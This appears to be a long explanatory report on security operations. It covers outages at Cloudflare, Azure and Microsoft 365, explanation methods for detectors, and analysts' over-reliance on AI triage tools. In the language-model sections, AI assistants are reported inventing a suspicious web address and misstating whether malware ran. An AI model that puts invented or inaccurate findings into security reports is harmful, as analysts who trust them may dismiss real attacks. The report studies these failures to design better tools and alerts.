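Martin Greenfield, who runs the monitoring company Quod Orbis, argues in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019* that automatic configuration "also scales failure" when it spreads instantly, and that Cloudflare lacked automatic checks on the file before it went live. His company has an interest in selling such checks, but he seems to be right here. Cloudflare has good reason to distribute the file quickly, since bot operators change tactics often, but counting the rows first would have added almost no delay. Cloudflare has since promised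 to check files it generates as strictly as user input.

### Telling a fault from an attack

Prince's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, but his narrative puts the start at 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They had three reasons to suspect an attack.

The errors came and went because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so the whole system would recover and then fail again. Prince calls this very unusual for an internal error. Eventually every part of the cluster was producing bad files, and the failure became constant.

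Cloudflare's public status page also went down. An outside provider hosts the page, and it doesn't depend on Cloudflare's systems, so some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both, but it was a coincidence. The company had also recently faced a series of very large DDoS attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked machines, and engineers mentioned these attacks in their incident chat as a possible cause.

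The most visible symptom was also misleading. Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products rely on, was responding badly and had elevated traffic. Until 13:05, engineers tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. They then routed it and the login service Access around the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped new files from being generated automatically and finished testing an old one. They deployed the old file worldwide at 14:30, which ended most of the outage. The last services recovered at 17:06.

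Engineers spent about 70% of the time between the first errors and the main repair looking for the cause. Prince doesn't say how long they thought they were under attack, so that mistake may account for only part of the delay.

Some information could probably have ruled out an attack sooner. The table below is an inference from Prince's account, because Cloudflare hasn't published a test of which evidence would have helped.

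| Evidence | Likely in a flood attack | In Cloudflare's outage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by proxy version | Depends on which customers the attacker chose | Errors on the new version, zero scores on the old |
| Rows in the feature file | About 60, as usual | More than 200 in the bad files |
| Times when errors start and stop | Whenever the attacker chooses | Only after a new file, every five minutes |
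| Recent internal changes | Any link would be a coincidence | A permission change 23 minutes before the errors |

The split between proxy versions would have been strong evidence, because an attacker has no obvious way to tell which websites use which version. The row count would have been even better, since it points to the faulty file. The list of recent changes is less useful than it looks in hindsight, because a company of Cloudflare's size makes many changes in any half-hour, and a database permission seems to have little to do with websites failing.

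The crash was also a clue, because it came from an error inside the program rather than a shortage of capacity. But the message that Prince reproduces recorded only that some step had returned an error. It contained no mention of the feature file or the limit of 200, so an engineer would still have had to trace the error back through the code.

### Defences that enlarge the event

The first explanation for Azure's outage of 30 July 2024 was an unexplained "usage spike", according to The Stack. Microsoft then acknowledged that a DDoS attack had initially triggered the outage, and said that an error in its defences seemed to have "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". Microsoft's later review, which a customer reproduced in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), gives a different sequence of events.

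The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC. It was a SYN flood, in which many machines start connections and never complete them, tying up the target's capacity. Azure's defences handled it automatically, with minimal effect on customers. The outage began an hour later, when the defences were switching off.

During the attack, Azure had sent traffic through its DDoS protection service. At 11:45 it was returning traffic to the normal route, but a local power cut prevented it from updating the routes at one European site. Traffic within Europe therefore kept passing through the protection service, which would have been harmless by itself. But an unrelated, previously unnoticed configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe to the protection service in Europe. The combined traffic caused congestion, and customers in several regions had slow or failed connections.

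Microsoft's monitors detected the trouble at 11:47. Engineers rerouted traffic, which ended most of the trouble by 13:58, but some connections kept failing. The timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that engineers discovered at 16:15 that a device in Europe was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. At 16:58 they had the system resend the command, but the system couldn't reach the device. They finished removing the device from the network at 19:32.

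The defence caused the damage, but only after it had dealt with the attack. An operator who saw connections failing an hour after a real flood might reasonably suspect a second flood and keep the protection on, which would be the wrong response. Microsoft promised better monitoring for cases where the protection service is still carrying traffic but its control system can't reach it.

A defence's own effects can also trigger it again. A health check, which detects broken servers, prolonged an outage of Azure's AI services in Sweden on 29 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). An internal service had cleared its stored data during an update, so it sent many more requests to a shared backend service. Traffic to the backend rose to about 20 times its normal level and used up the available network connections.

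Each copy of the backend had to pass a health check by connecting to a database, and Azure automatically restarted any copy that failed. The database was healthy, but the copies had no free connections to reach it. Each restart put more load on the remaining copies, which then failed the check too. Engineers tried adding computing power, but it didn't help. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on reaching the database, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. Customers had been having problems for nearly six hours.

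Automatic responses can also help. In a separate Azure outage the following day, some network gateways couldn't retrieve their configuration. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they automatically loaded the last configuration that had worked, and their connections came back. Unlike restarting the servers in Sweden, this response didn't add to the load on the failing system.

Diagnostic tools can also make an outage worse. When Cloudflare's proxy crashed, the company's debugging systems automatically collected extra information about each error, which used so much processing power that Cloudflare's responses slowed down significantly.

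### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft 365, which includes Microsoft's email and office software, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and did not fully recover until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted all takeoffs after a telecommunications failure. Outages at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed within days.

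Officials had to address whether recent tech outages were an attack on the country before the causes were clear. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the outages raised fears of a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, also denied that a hostile actor was responsible. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Microsoft had no evidence of an attack or security breach in its own outage.

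The evidence for these denials varies. Microsoft has published a detailed account. The FAA said that work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. To that system's operators, this could have looked much like a denial-of-service attack. Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an internal update, which are plausible explanations but give outsiders little to check. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

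Arun Sundararajan suggested that organisations have become much better at finding problems in their systems but not as fast at fixing them. If that's right, and they respond by rushing out repairs, days with unusual traffic and emergency logins will become more common. Detectors will then operate more often in conditions that differ from their training data.

#### How Microsoft 365 failed

In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that pass traffic to its services. The update contained a defect that made processes on a busy server wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had tested the update on weaker ones. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months.

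In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the gateways that also handled email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. In its preliminary report, the company had blamed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway's total, on an unrelated issue from the day before.

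The system then automatically redistributed traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, as designed. The healthy servers had the same defect, so the extra load made them more likely to fail too. If total traffic stays constant and spreads evenly over the working servers, each handles about 16% more than usual when 14% of servers are missing, and five times its usual load when 80% are missing. In the incident, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in under two hours.

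Traffic redistribution, though not a security defence, failed in the same way as the health check in Sweden. Both systems correctly detected that a server wasn't responding, and both reacted by increasing the load on the rest. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure, and that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they returned. Engineers couldn't quickly reverse the July change by their normal methods, so they had to write a new update.

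Microsoft took about three hours to work out why its servers were so busy. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that engineers received an urgent alert at about 16:20 UTC and had determined by 19:20 that traffic had not increased overall. The remaining servers were busy because so many others were out of service. A graph of load per server would look much the same in a flood attack. Graphing total incoming traffic beside the number of working servers would probably have separated the two explanations sooner, although that is also an inference, and users' repeated attempts to reconnect might have made the difference less clear.

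#### Security products failed too

Microsoft's final report lists Microsoft Defender, its family of security products, among the affected services. It also lists Purview, which protects and manages data, and Intune, which manages employees' devices. Kelly (2026) also reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that many customers couldn't reach Defender.

Defender for Office can remove malicious emails after delivery, once Microsoft learns that they are dangerous. During the outage, this removal was late because updated threat intelligence was unavailable, according to the technology site Neowin's account of the final report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). As with Cloudflare's spam filter, the detector lost an input, and dangerous messages may have stayed in people's inboxes for longer.

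Users also had trouble opening links protected by Safe Links, which checks a web address when somebody clicks on it. Some could skip the check, depending on their organisation's policy. That choice is a trade-off between failing open, which lets traffic through when a security check breaks, and failing closed, which blocks it. A headline beside iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reported that phishers were quick to exploit the outage. An accidental failure and a real attack can therefore happen at the same time, so an operator who has correctly ruled out an attack as the cause still has to look for attacks.

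Security analysts may have to work without their usual tools. On 2 December 2025, a failure of the Microsoft Defender portal cut many organisations off from security alerts and from the data they use to search for intruders. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Informational* (2025), a notice from a group that shares security information among health organisations, cites reports that the failure lasted over ten hours. A spike in traffic overloaded the portal's processors, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Defender XDR Portal Suffered Brief Outage, Now Fully Restored*. Laptops and servers may still produce alerts during such a failure, but analysts who rely on the portal can't read them.

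## What an explanation must tell an operator

An analyst who opens a surprising alert has to decide whether to believe it. She may need a local explanation, which covers why the detector raised this alert, or a global explanation, which covers how the detector behaves in general. She may also need to know the current state of the whole system, which neither explanation covers. That means knowing which detectors are working, whether their data is arriving, what the software has already blocked and what it will do next.

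During an incident, the state of the system can matter as much as the reason for an alert. When Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor a bot score of zero, analyzing an individual request could not have explained the score, because nothing in the request had produced it. Website owners needed to know that scoring had failed. At the Irish health service, staff needed to know that the antivirus software had let the intruder's tools run.

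### Rules that people can read

A hand-written rule can serve as its own explanation, because an operator can compare its text with the event that triggered it. On 21 May 2026, Palo Alto Networks customers reported that one of the company's firewall signatures was blocking legitimate traffic. The company's *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) traces the fault to a few characters of pattern matching.

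The signature was meant to protect D-Link routers. A device that joins a network sends its hostname when it asks for an address. An attacker can hide an operating-system command in that name, and a vulnerable router will run it. The signature searched hostnames for a command string but didn't check whether the string stood alone, so it also matched ordinary names that contained the same letters. Palo Alto Networks doesn't name the string. If it had been "cat", a command that displays files, a machine named "catherine-laptop" would have matched. By the evening of 22 May, the company had released a corrected signature.

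Anyone comparing the signature with a blocked hostname could see this error and predict which other machines it would affect. If a learned classifier had given the same laptop a score of 0.93, an engineer could have raised the threshold, exempted the laptop or retrained the model, but she couldn't have found the mistake by reading the model, as she could with the signature.

Readable rules take a lot of work to maintain. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners. One manager said that even his best people's signatures lasted no more than 30 to 90 days. The interviewees also didn't find rules consistently easier to understand than learned models. A complicated rule may be clear only to its author, and the same manager said his staff first responded to a puzzling alert by asking, "Who wrote the signature?"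 A vendor's customers may see only the signature's name and number. Finding the responsible rule can also take time, as it did when GitHub had to search for old blocking rules.

A rule's name can also mislead, because it describes the attack its author had in mind. An operator who reads "command injection" beside a blocked laptop may start looking for an intruder. In this case the name also mentioned D-Link routers, which gave a company that owned none good reason to doubt the alert.

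### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for a detector's score among the features of an event. The most common method is SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, give the formula for the credit φ of feature i:

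φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in expected score when i is added to S. The left-hand bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could become known.

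Suppose a detector scores logins on two features, an unfamiliar country and a new mail-forwarding instruction. The average score is 0.10. It rises to 0.30 if only the country is known, to 0.40 if only the forwarding is known, and to 0.90 with both. With two features, each order has a weight of ½:

- Country: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35
- Forwarding: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

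The credits add up to 0.80, the gap between this login's score and the average. An analyst can see from them that the forwarding instruction counted for a little more than the country, but not that 0.30 of the gap came from the combination of the two features. Their separate effects add up to only 0.50.

#### What counts as unknown

A detector needs a value for every feature, so SHAP needs a way to treat a feature as unknown. One approach, conditional SHAP, averages the detector's output over records that share the known features. Mohseni and colleagues prove that this method can credit features the detector never uses.

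Suppose the detector uses only the country. This login still scores 0.90 and the average is still 0.10, but logins at 3 a.m. average 0.50 because many of them come from abroad. The hour then gets ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.20, a quarter of the total credit, even though changing the hour would never change the score. An analyst could waste time investigating why the accountant logged in at that hour.

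The credit's sign can also reverse. If an outage brings in dozens of local engineers at night, the average for 3 a.m. logins might fall to 0.05. If the overall average stayed at 0.10, software using the new data would give the hour a credit of −0.025. The hour would then seem to count in the login's favour, even though the detector had not changed.

Credit also spreads across features that carry the same information. In theory, a feature with one exact copy keeps half its credit, and one with nine copies keeps a tenth. Mohseni and colleagues tested this by duplicating 20 of a malware detector's features. The originals lost 49.5% of their credit, while the detector's accuracy didn't change. The paper describes the detector as fixed but attributes some results to how the software chose between duplicates while building decision trees, so the detector may have been retrained with the copies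 and used some of them. Either way, one strong sign of malware can look like several weak ones if the feature table records it several times.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a small decision tree in which the largest Shapley value goes to a feature that plays no part in the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. The proof doesn't establish how common they are in real detectors. But *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) tested SHAP on attacks against 5G networks and found that its explanations for attacks of the same kind were less consistent than those of a logic-based method, and that it missed some features that mattered to security.

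The other approach, interventional SHAP, fills in unknown features with values from other records. This can produce impossible events, such as a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest packet. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that two detectors can give the same output for every valid connection and still get different explanations, because their outputs differ for impossible connections.

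### Simple surrogate models

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) describes how LIME explains a single prediction by building a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the event, gets the detector's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, such as a weighted sum of the features. The weights serve as the explanation.

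When an explanation lists weights from a surrogate, a formula that imitates the detector, those weights describe the surrogate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that an operator also needs to know the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the real detector near the event being explained. Without that figure, the operator can't tell whether the weights describe a poor imitation.

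LIME's altered copies can be impossible events too. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and in six of them standard LIME chose exactly the same top features on every run. When they repaired the copies to obey the rules of network traffic, the average overlap between runs fell from 1.0 to 0.575, which for lists of five features would mean sharing three or four. They also changed how LIME sampled its copies, so removing the impossible events may not account for the whole drop. Still, an analyst who got the same answer from standard LIME five times in a row could have mistaken that consistency for reliability, when it partly reflected how LIME made its copies.

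Explanation methods can also disagree about the same detector. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP ranked the same neural network's features so differently that the correlation between the rankings was −0.14, and neither ranking is necessarily right.

These methods also take time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured about 1.7 seconds per explanation for their version of LIME and between a quarter of a second and two seconds for their version of SHAP. At two seconds each, one machine would need more than five hours to explain the 10,000 alerts from the unusual day in the base-rate example. Two faster methods for neural networks took 7 and 55 milliseconds.

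#### Trees that exposed shortcuts

A surrogate can also imitate a detector's behaviour as a whole. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) built Trustee, a program that turns any learned model into a small decision tree. They used it to examine published network models whose code and data were public.

One neural network separated virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic almost perfectly, but it had only learned to tell two recording formats apart. A decision tree that gave the same answers on all the test data showed this. The tree made only three decisions, using three bytes near the start of each recording that had nothing to do with VPNs. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, so the same byte position held part of a hardware address in one group and a protocol number in the other.

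An intrusion detector scored 0.999 on its original dataset by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Its decision tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. The dataset's harmless traffic came from inside the network and its attacks from outside, so the counter distinguished the two. When Jacobs and colleagues tested the detector on traffic from a university campus, its average F1 was 0.28, and it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Another detector had labelled the campus traffic, so some of the apparent errors, though hardly all, could be mistakes in the labels.

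The VPN tree also shows that a surrogate can mislead by leaving out most of how a detector works, even when it matches the detector's outputs. The tree matched the neural network perfectly, but when the researchers scrambled the three bytes the tree relied on, the network's accuracy didn't fall, because the network had other shortcuts. Its F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.398 only after they scrambled the first 128 bytes.

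Larger detectors need larger trees. One tree had 899 nodes before Trustee pruned it, too many for a person to follow. Someone who knows the traffic well has to examine the result, and finding no shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one. Trustee is therefore better suited to an audit before deployment than to an urgent decision during an incident.

### Similar past cases

Software can also show an analyst similar past alerts and what her colleagues concluded about them. Sixteen of the 18 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed expected this to help. They wanted recent examples from their own organisation. One developer recalled that matches from a worldwide collection had confused people.

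This method needs well-kept records, and it can repeat an old mistake. If an analyst wrongly closed an intrusion as harmless last month, the next analyst sees a reassuring precedent. A security engineer in the same study would instead treat the match as a reason to reopen the earlier case. An unusual incident will probably have no close match in the records, but software that always returns the five nearest cases will still return five, so it should show how close each one is.

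Past cases can supply a base rate that the other methods lack. Banstola and colleagues deployed their AI companion in a university SOC, where it marked 40 of 108 alerts as uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of those as benign, including 15 from one signature for a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students commonly used this service with their own devices, but none of the companion's tools contained that information. A list of previous closures might have settled those alerts sooner, although an intruder using the same service would also have matched the list.

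### Language-model rationales

Operators can read a language model's written reasons quickly, but checking them may be slow because an invented fact looks the same as a real one. Giving the model better context helps. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system that adds details of the network protocol to the model's instructions. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful than those the model wrote without the added details.

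*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of how well a model could summarise whole incidents. The researchers recruited 18 of the company's security analysts and chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each incident from its investigation notes. Fifteen of the analysts then compared these summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

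Evaluators preferred the human summary to the AI summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They reported missing details in 35% of the AI summaries and factual errors in 42%. Some errors would matter during a live incident. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, but its first stage had run and only the second had been stopped. Another gave the incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.

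Summaries did much better when analysts edited the model's drafts. Two other analysts compared 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%. But the originals were written during ordinary work, while participants in the experiment were asked to write good summaries. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be chance. Google ran the study in 2024 and has since released much stronger models, so the error rates are probably out of date.

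Kramer and colleagues also found that checking facts was the main burden for analysts who disliked the drafts. The university SOC reduced that burden by changing how its companion reported lookups. At first the companion gave the results as text, which was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. They used the companion on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, and analysts used it on another 105 tickets by the end of July 2026. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those.

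The screenshots worked because the companion's language model could produce only text, so it couldn't have made them up. A direct link to a log record has the same advantage if software other than the model creates it. Banstola and colleagues found one case where the model invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. It looked like a real finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. Two failed lookups were much easier to notice because the tools returned errors.

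Genuine evidence can still support a false conclusion. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading. The companion looked the malware up and reported it as though it were on the user's machine. A screenshot of that lookup would have been authentic, but nobody had found the file on the machine. Analysts seem to have judged the companion's facts separately from its conclusions. They used its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%.

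### Comparing explanation styles

Few experiments have tested how explanations and confidence scores change an analyst's decision to escalate, according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026). In one such experiment, reported in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four explanation styles with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, and every alert came with an AI recommendation.

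The styles were a confidence bar, a written rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, and a combination that showed a confidence bar with a button to reveal the reasons. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result. For example, it might say that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a threat list.

| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Combination |
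|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed decision after explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combination and the counterfactual both beat the other two styles on accuracy, but their scores didn't differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. Counterfactuals were the most tiring. Participants read the written rationales fastest. Novices sometimes accepted these rationales uncritically, which is one of several signs that explanations can increase deference.

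These results can help choose between explanation styles, but they don't establish that any explanation is better than none, because every participant always had one. Each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, also reports a "trust calibration" score that was highest for the combination. That score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it can't show whether they trusted it at the right times. Measuring that would have required comparing their responses when the AI was right with those when it was wrong.

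### Does accuracy matter more?

Supporters of opaque models argue that these models catch attacks which readable rules miss, so a SOC should accept the loss of explanation. Practitioners partly agree. Ten of the 18 interviewed by Mink and colleagues named effectiveness as a factor in choosing tools, and customers reportedly abandon a product quickly if it raises too many false alarms. But ten also named usability, which includes being able to understand the output. If conditions stayed the same as in testing, it would be hard to justify choosing the less accurate of two detectors just because it was easier to read.

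During an incident, the operator often has to decide whether a detector's tested accuracy still holds. Jacobs and colleagues examined a classifier that detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing part of its memory, with perfect precision and recall on test data that contained as few as three examples of the attack. The decision trees they used to explain it showed that the classifier could identify the attack from the size of the server's responses or from the long gaps between them, which occurred because the attacker in the recordings never closed the connection. When the researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, the classifier missed every one. An operator who knew only the perfect score would have taken the lack of alerts to mean there was no attack.

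Confidence scores can fail in the same way. A score that gave the correct chance of an attack on normal days would overstate it about tenfold on the unusual day in the base-rate example, and nothing on the screen would show that the score was wrong.

A SOC should measure a detector's accuracy continuously, but this can't replace explanations during an incident because it depends on verdicts from finished investigations, which arrive too late. An operator can check sooner whether the detector's inputs are complete, whether it has changed recently and whether it is suddenly raising far more alerts than usual.

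The objection does apply to feature attribution, which would not have helped during Cloudflare's outage. A wrong explanation can also be worse than none. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that it might persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

### What an alert should show first

One of the managers compared an alert from a learned model to a car's "check engine light" because it showed that something was wrong but not what to do about it. He wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but he also thought such advice was risky because a wrong instruction could make things worse. When an operator has a minute to decide, showing what the system has done and how to stop it is therefore more urgent than recommending a next step.

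Rajhans suggests putting a short summary first and letting analysts open the details. None of these studies tested a complete alert design in a live incident, so the table below is inferred from their findings and from the failures at Cloudflare and the Irish health service. It uses the accountant's login at 3:12 a.m. as an example.

| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | Login to the accountant's account from a country where the company has no office |
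| The reason, with links to the records | Foreign login followed by a new mail-forwarding instruction; links to both log entries |
| Evidence against an attack | The login came from her usual laptop |
| Action already taken | Forwarding blocked at 3:13; account still active |
| Next automatic action | Account will be disabled at 3:28; button to cancel |
| State of the detector | Rule changed yesterday; 40 alerts in the past hour, usually two |
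| Missing data | Address reputation lookup failed; two of twelve directory servers are sending no logs |

The main explanation leaves out SHAP values and surrogate models, which can go behind a button with a note on how the software calculated them. Similar cases can go there too, unless one is so close that it would probably settle the question.

An alert should list missing data on its own line because a failed check can look like a reassuring one. "No threats found" may mean that a reputation service had nothing bad on record, or that it never replied. On 12 of the 108 tickets at the university SOC, the companion's tools returned nothing about the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and analysts had to gather that information by hand. An analyst with less time might have taken the missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong. If a detector can't calculate a score, the alert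 should show that the score is missing and why, instead of showing a zero.

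## How analysts come to rely on the machine too much

Analysts can miss or dismiss evidence even when an alert shows it clearly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, so an analyst may explain away a log entry that contradicts the machine. Complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a machine they expect to work, and it may lead an analyst not to open the log at all.

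The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence of automation bias in aviation, medical diagnosis and, more recently, work with generative AI. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations who had used language models. As these practitioners delegated more work to the models, they worried less about false positives and more about missing attacks through over-reliance. The interviewers had put over-reliance on a list of five risks to discuss, so its prominence partly reflects their questions.

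### False accusations and false clearances

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises decades of research on two kinds of error that over-reliance can cause. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as disabling the accountant's account when she is only on holiday. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Analysts get much less feedback on omissions, since missed attacks produce no ticket.

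AI triage agents blur the distinction between following wrong advice and missing an attack, because they also give verdicts on events they classify as harmless, often with reasons. An analyst who dismisses a real attack because the agent called it harmless has done both. It is simpler to sort the errors by the agent's verdict, into false accusations (false positives) and false clearances (false negatives).

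At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts sometimes overruled the AI companion when it called a ticket malicious, but never when it called one benign. They closed seven of 108 tickets as benign despite a malicious verdict, and agreed with the companion on all of the other 38 tickets it called benign. The analysts may have been in the habit of trusting benign verdicts, but the companion may also have been right about all 38, since most alerts are harmless and nobody independently rechecked these. An experiment would need to include deliberately wrong verdicts to distinguish between these explanations.

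### Why a reliable machine gets less checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental evidence and explains complacency and bias largely in terms of attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An analyst with ten open tickets will tend to spend her time on the ones the machine hasn't resolved.

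Relying on an agent is often sensible. If it is right about 95% of the emails it clears, an analyst has to check 20, on average, to find one mistake. After several weeks of finding almost nothing, she may well check less. Even when she does look, she may miss a mistake because of the prevalence effect, the tendency to overlook things that rarely appear.

How much people rely on AI also depends on the effort needed to correct it and their attitude towards it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

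Analysts' early experience with an AI tool may affect how much they rely on it later. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants sort simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants who saw a run of correct advice early on often came to accept nearly all of the tool's advice. Those who met an early error often kept overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants also accepted advice more readily when it was worded confidently. These findings are plausible but weakly supported. Malamas and Koutras give no participant numbers or statistical tests, and not all participants were SOC analysts. They also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it hard to see why only some of them met early errors.

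Over-reliance can also hide doubt from the next reader. On 26 tickets at the university SOC, analysts deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reasons, but a colleague who later looks up a similar case will find a firm verdict with no sign of that uncertainty.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence on over-reliance in security work comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent he tested. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, decides whether each is malicious and writes a short explanation.

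Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The emails that the agent considered malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the agent's order, but didn't know that an agent had ordered them.

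The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. To make a false clearance, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and swapped the explanation for one that suited the email's content. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made false accusations in a similar way.

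Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent correctly labeled four as malicious and 19 as harmless. The other two were planted errors, in which it cleared a malicious email and flagged a harmless one. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Those figures match the planted errors exactly, since four of the five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

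| | Control group | Aware group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email that the agent had cleared | 17% | 46% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |
| Called the falsely accused email malicious | 48% | 54% | 6 points (p = 0.57) |
| Recognised malicious emails that the agent had caught | 82% | 88% | 6 points (p = 0.37) |
| Recognised harmless emails that the agent had cleared | 65% | 86% | 21 points (p = 0.009) |

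Analysts who saw the agent's verdict were far more likely to miss an attack that it had wrongly cleared. Each analyst saw only one such email, and about 26 of the 56 who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with about nine of the 52 controls. With so few analysts, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's accusations. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls did, which suggests that they were looking into them. But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect here either. By the same rough calculation, a false accusation could have made analysts anywhere from 13 percentage points less likely to 24 points more likely to judge the email malicious.

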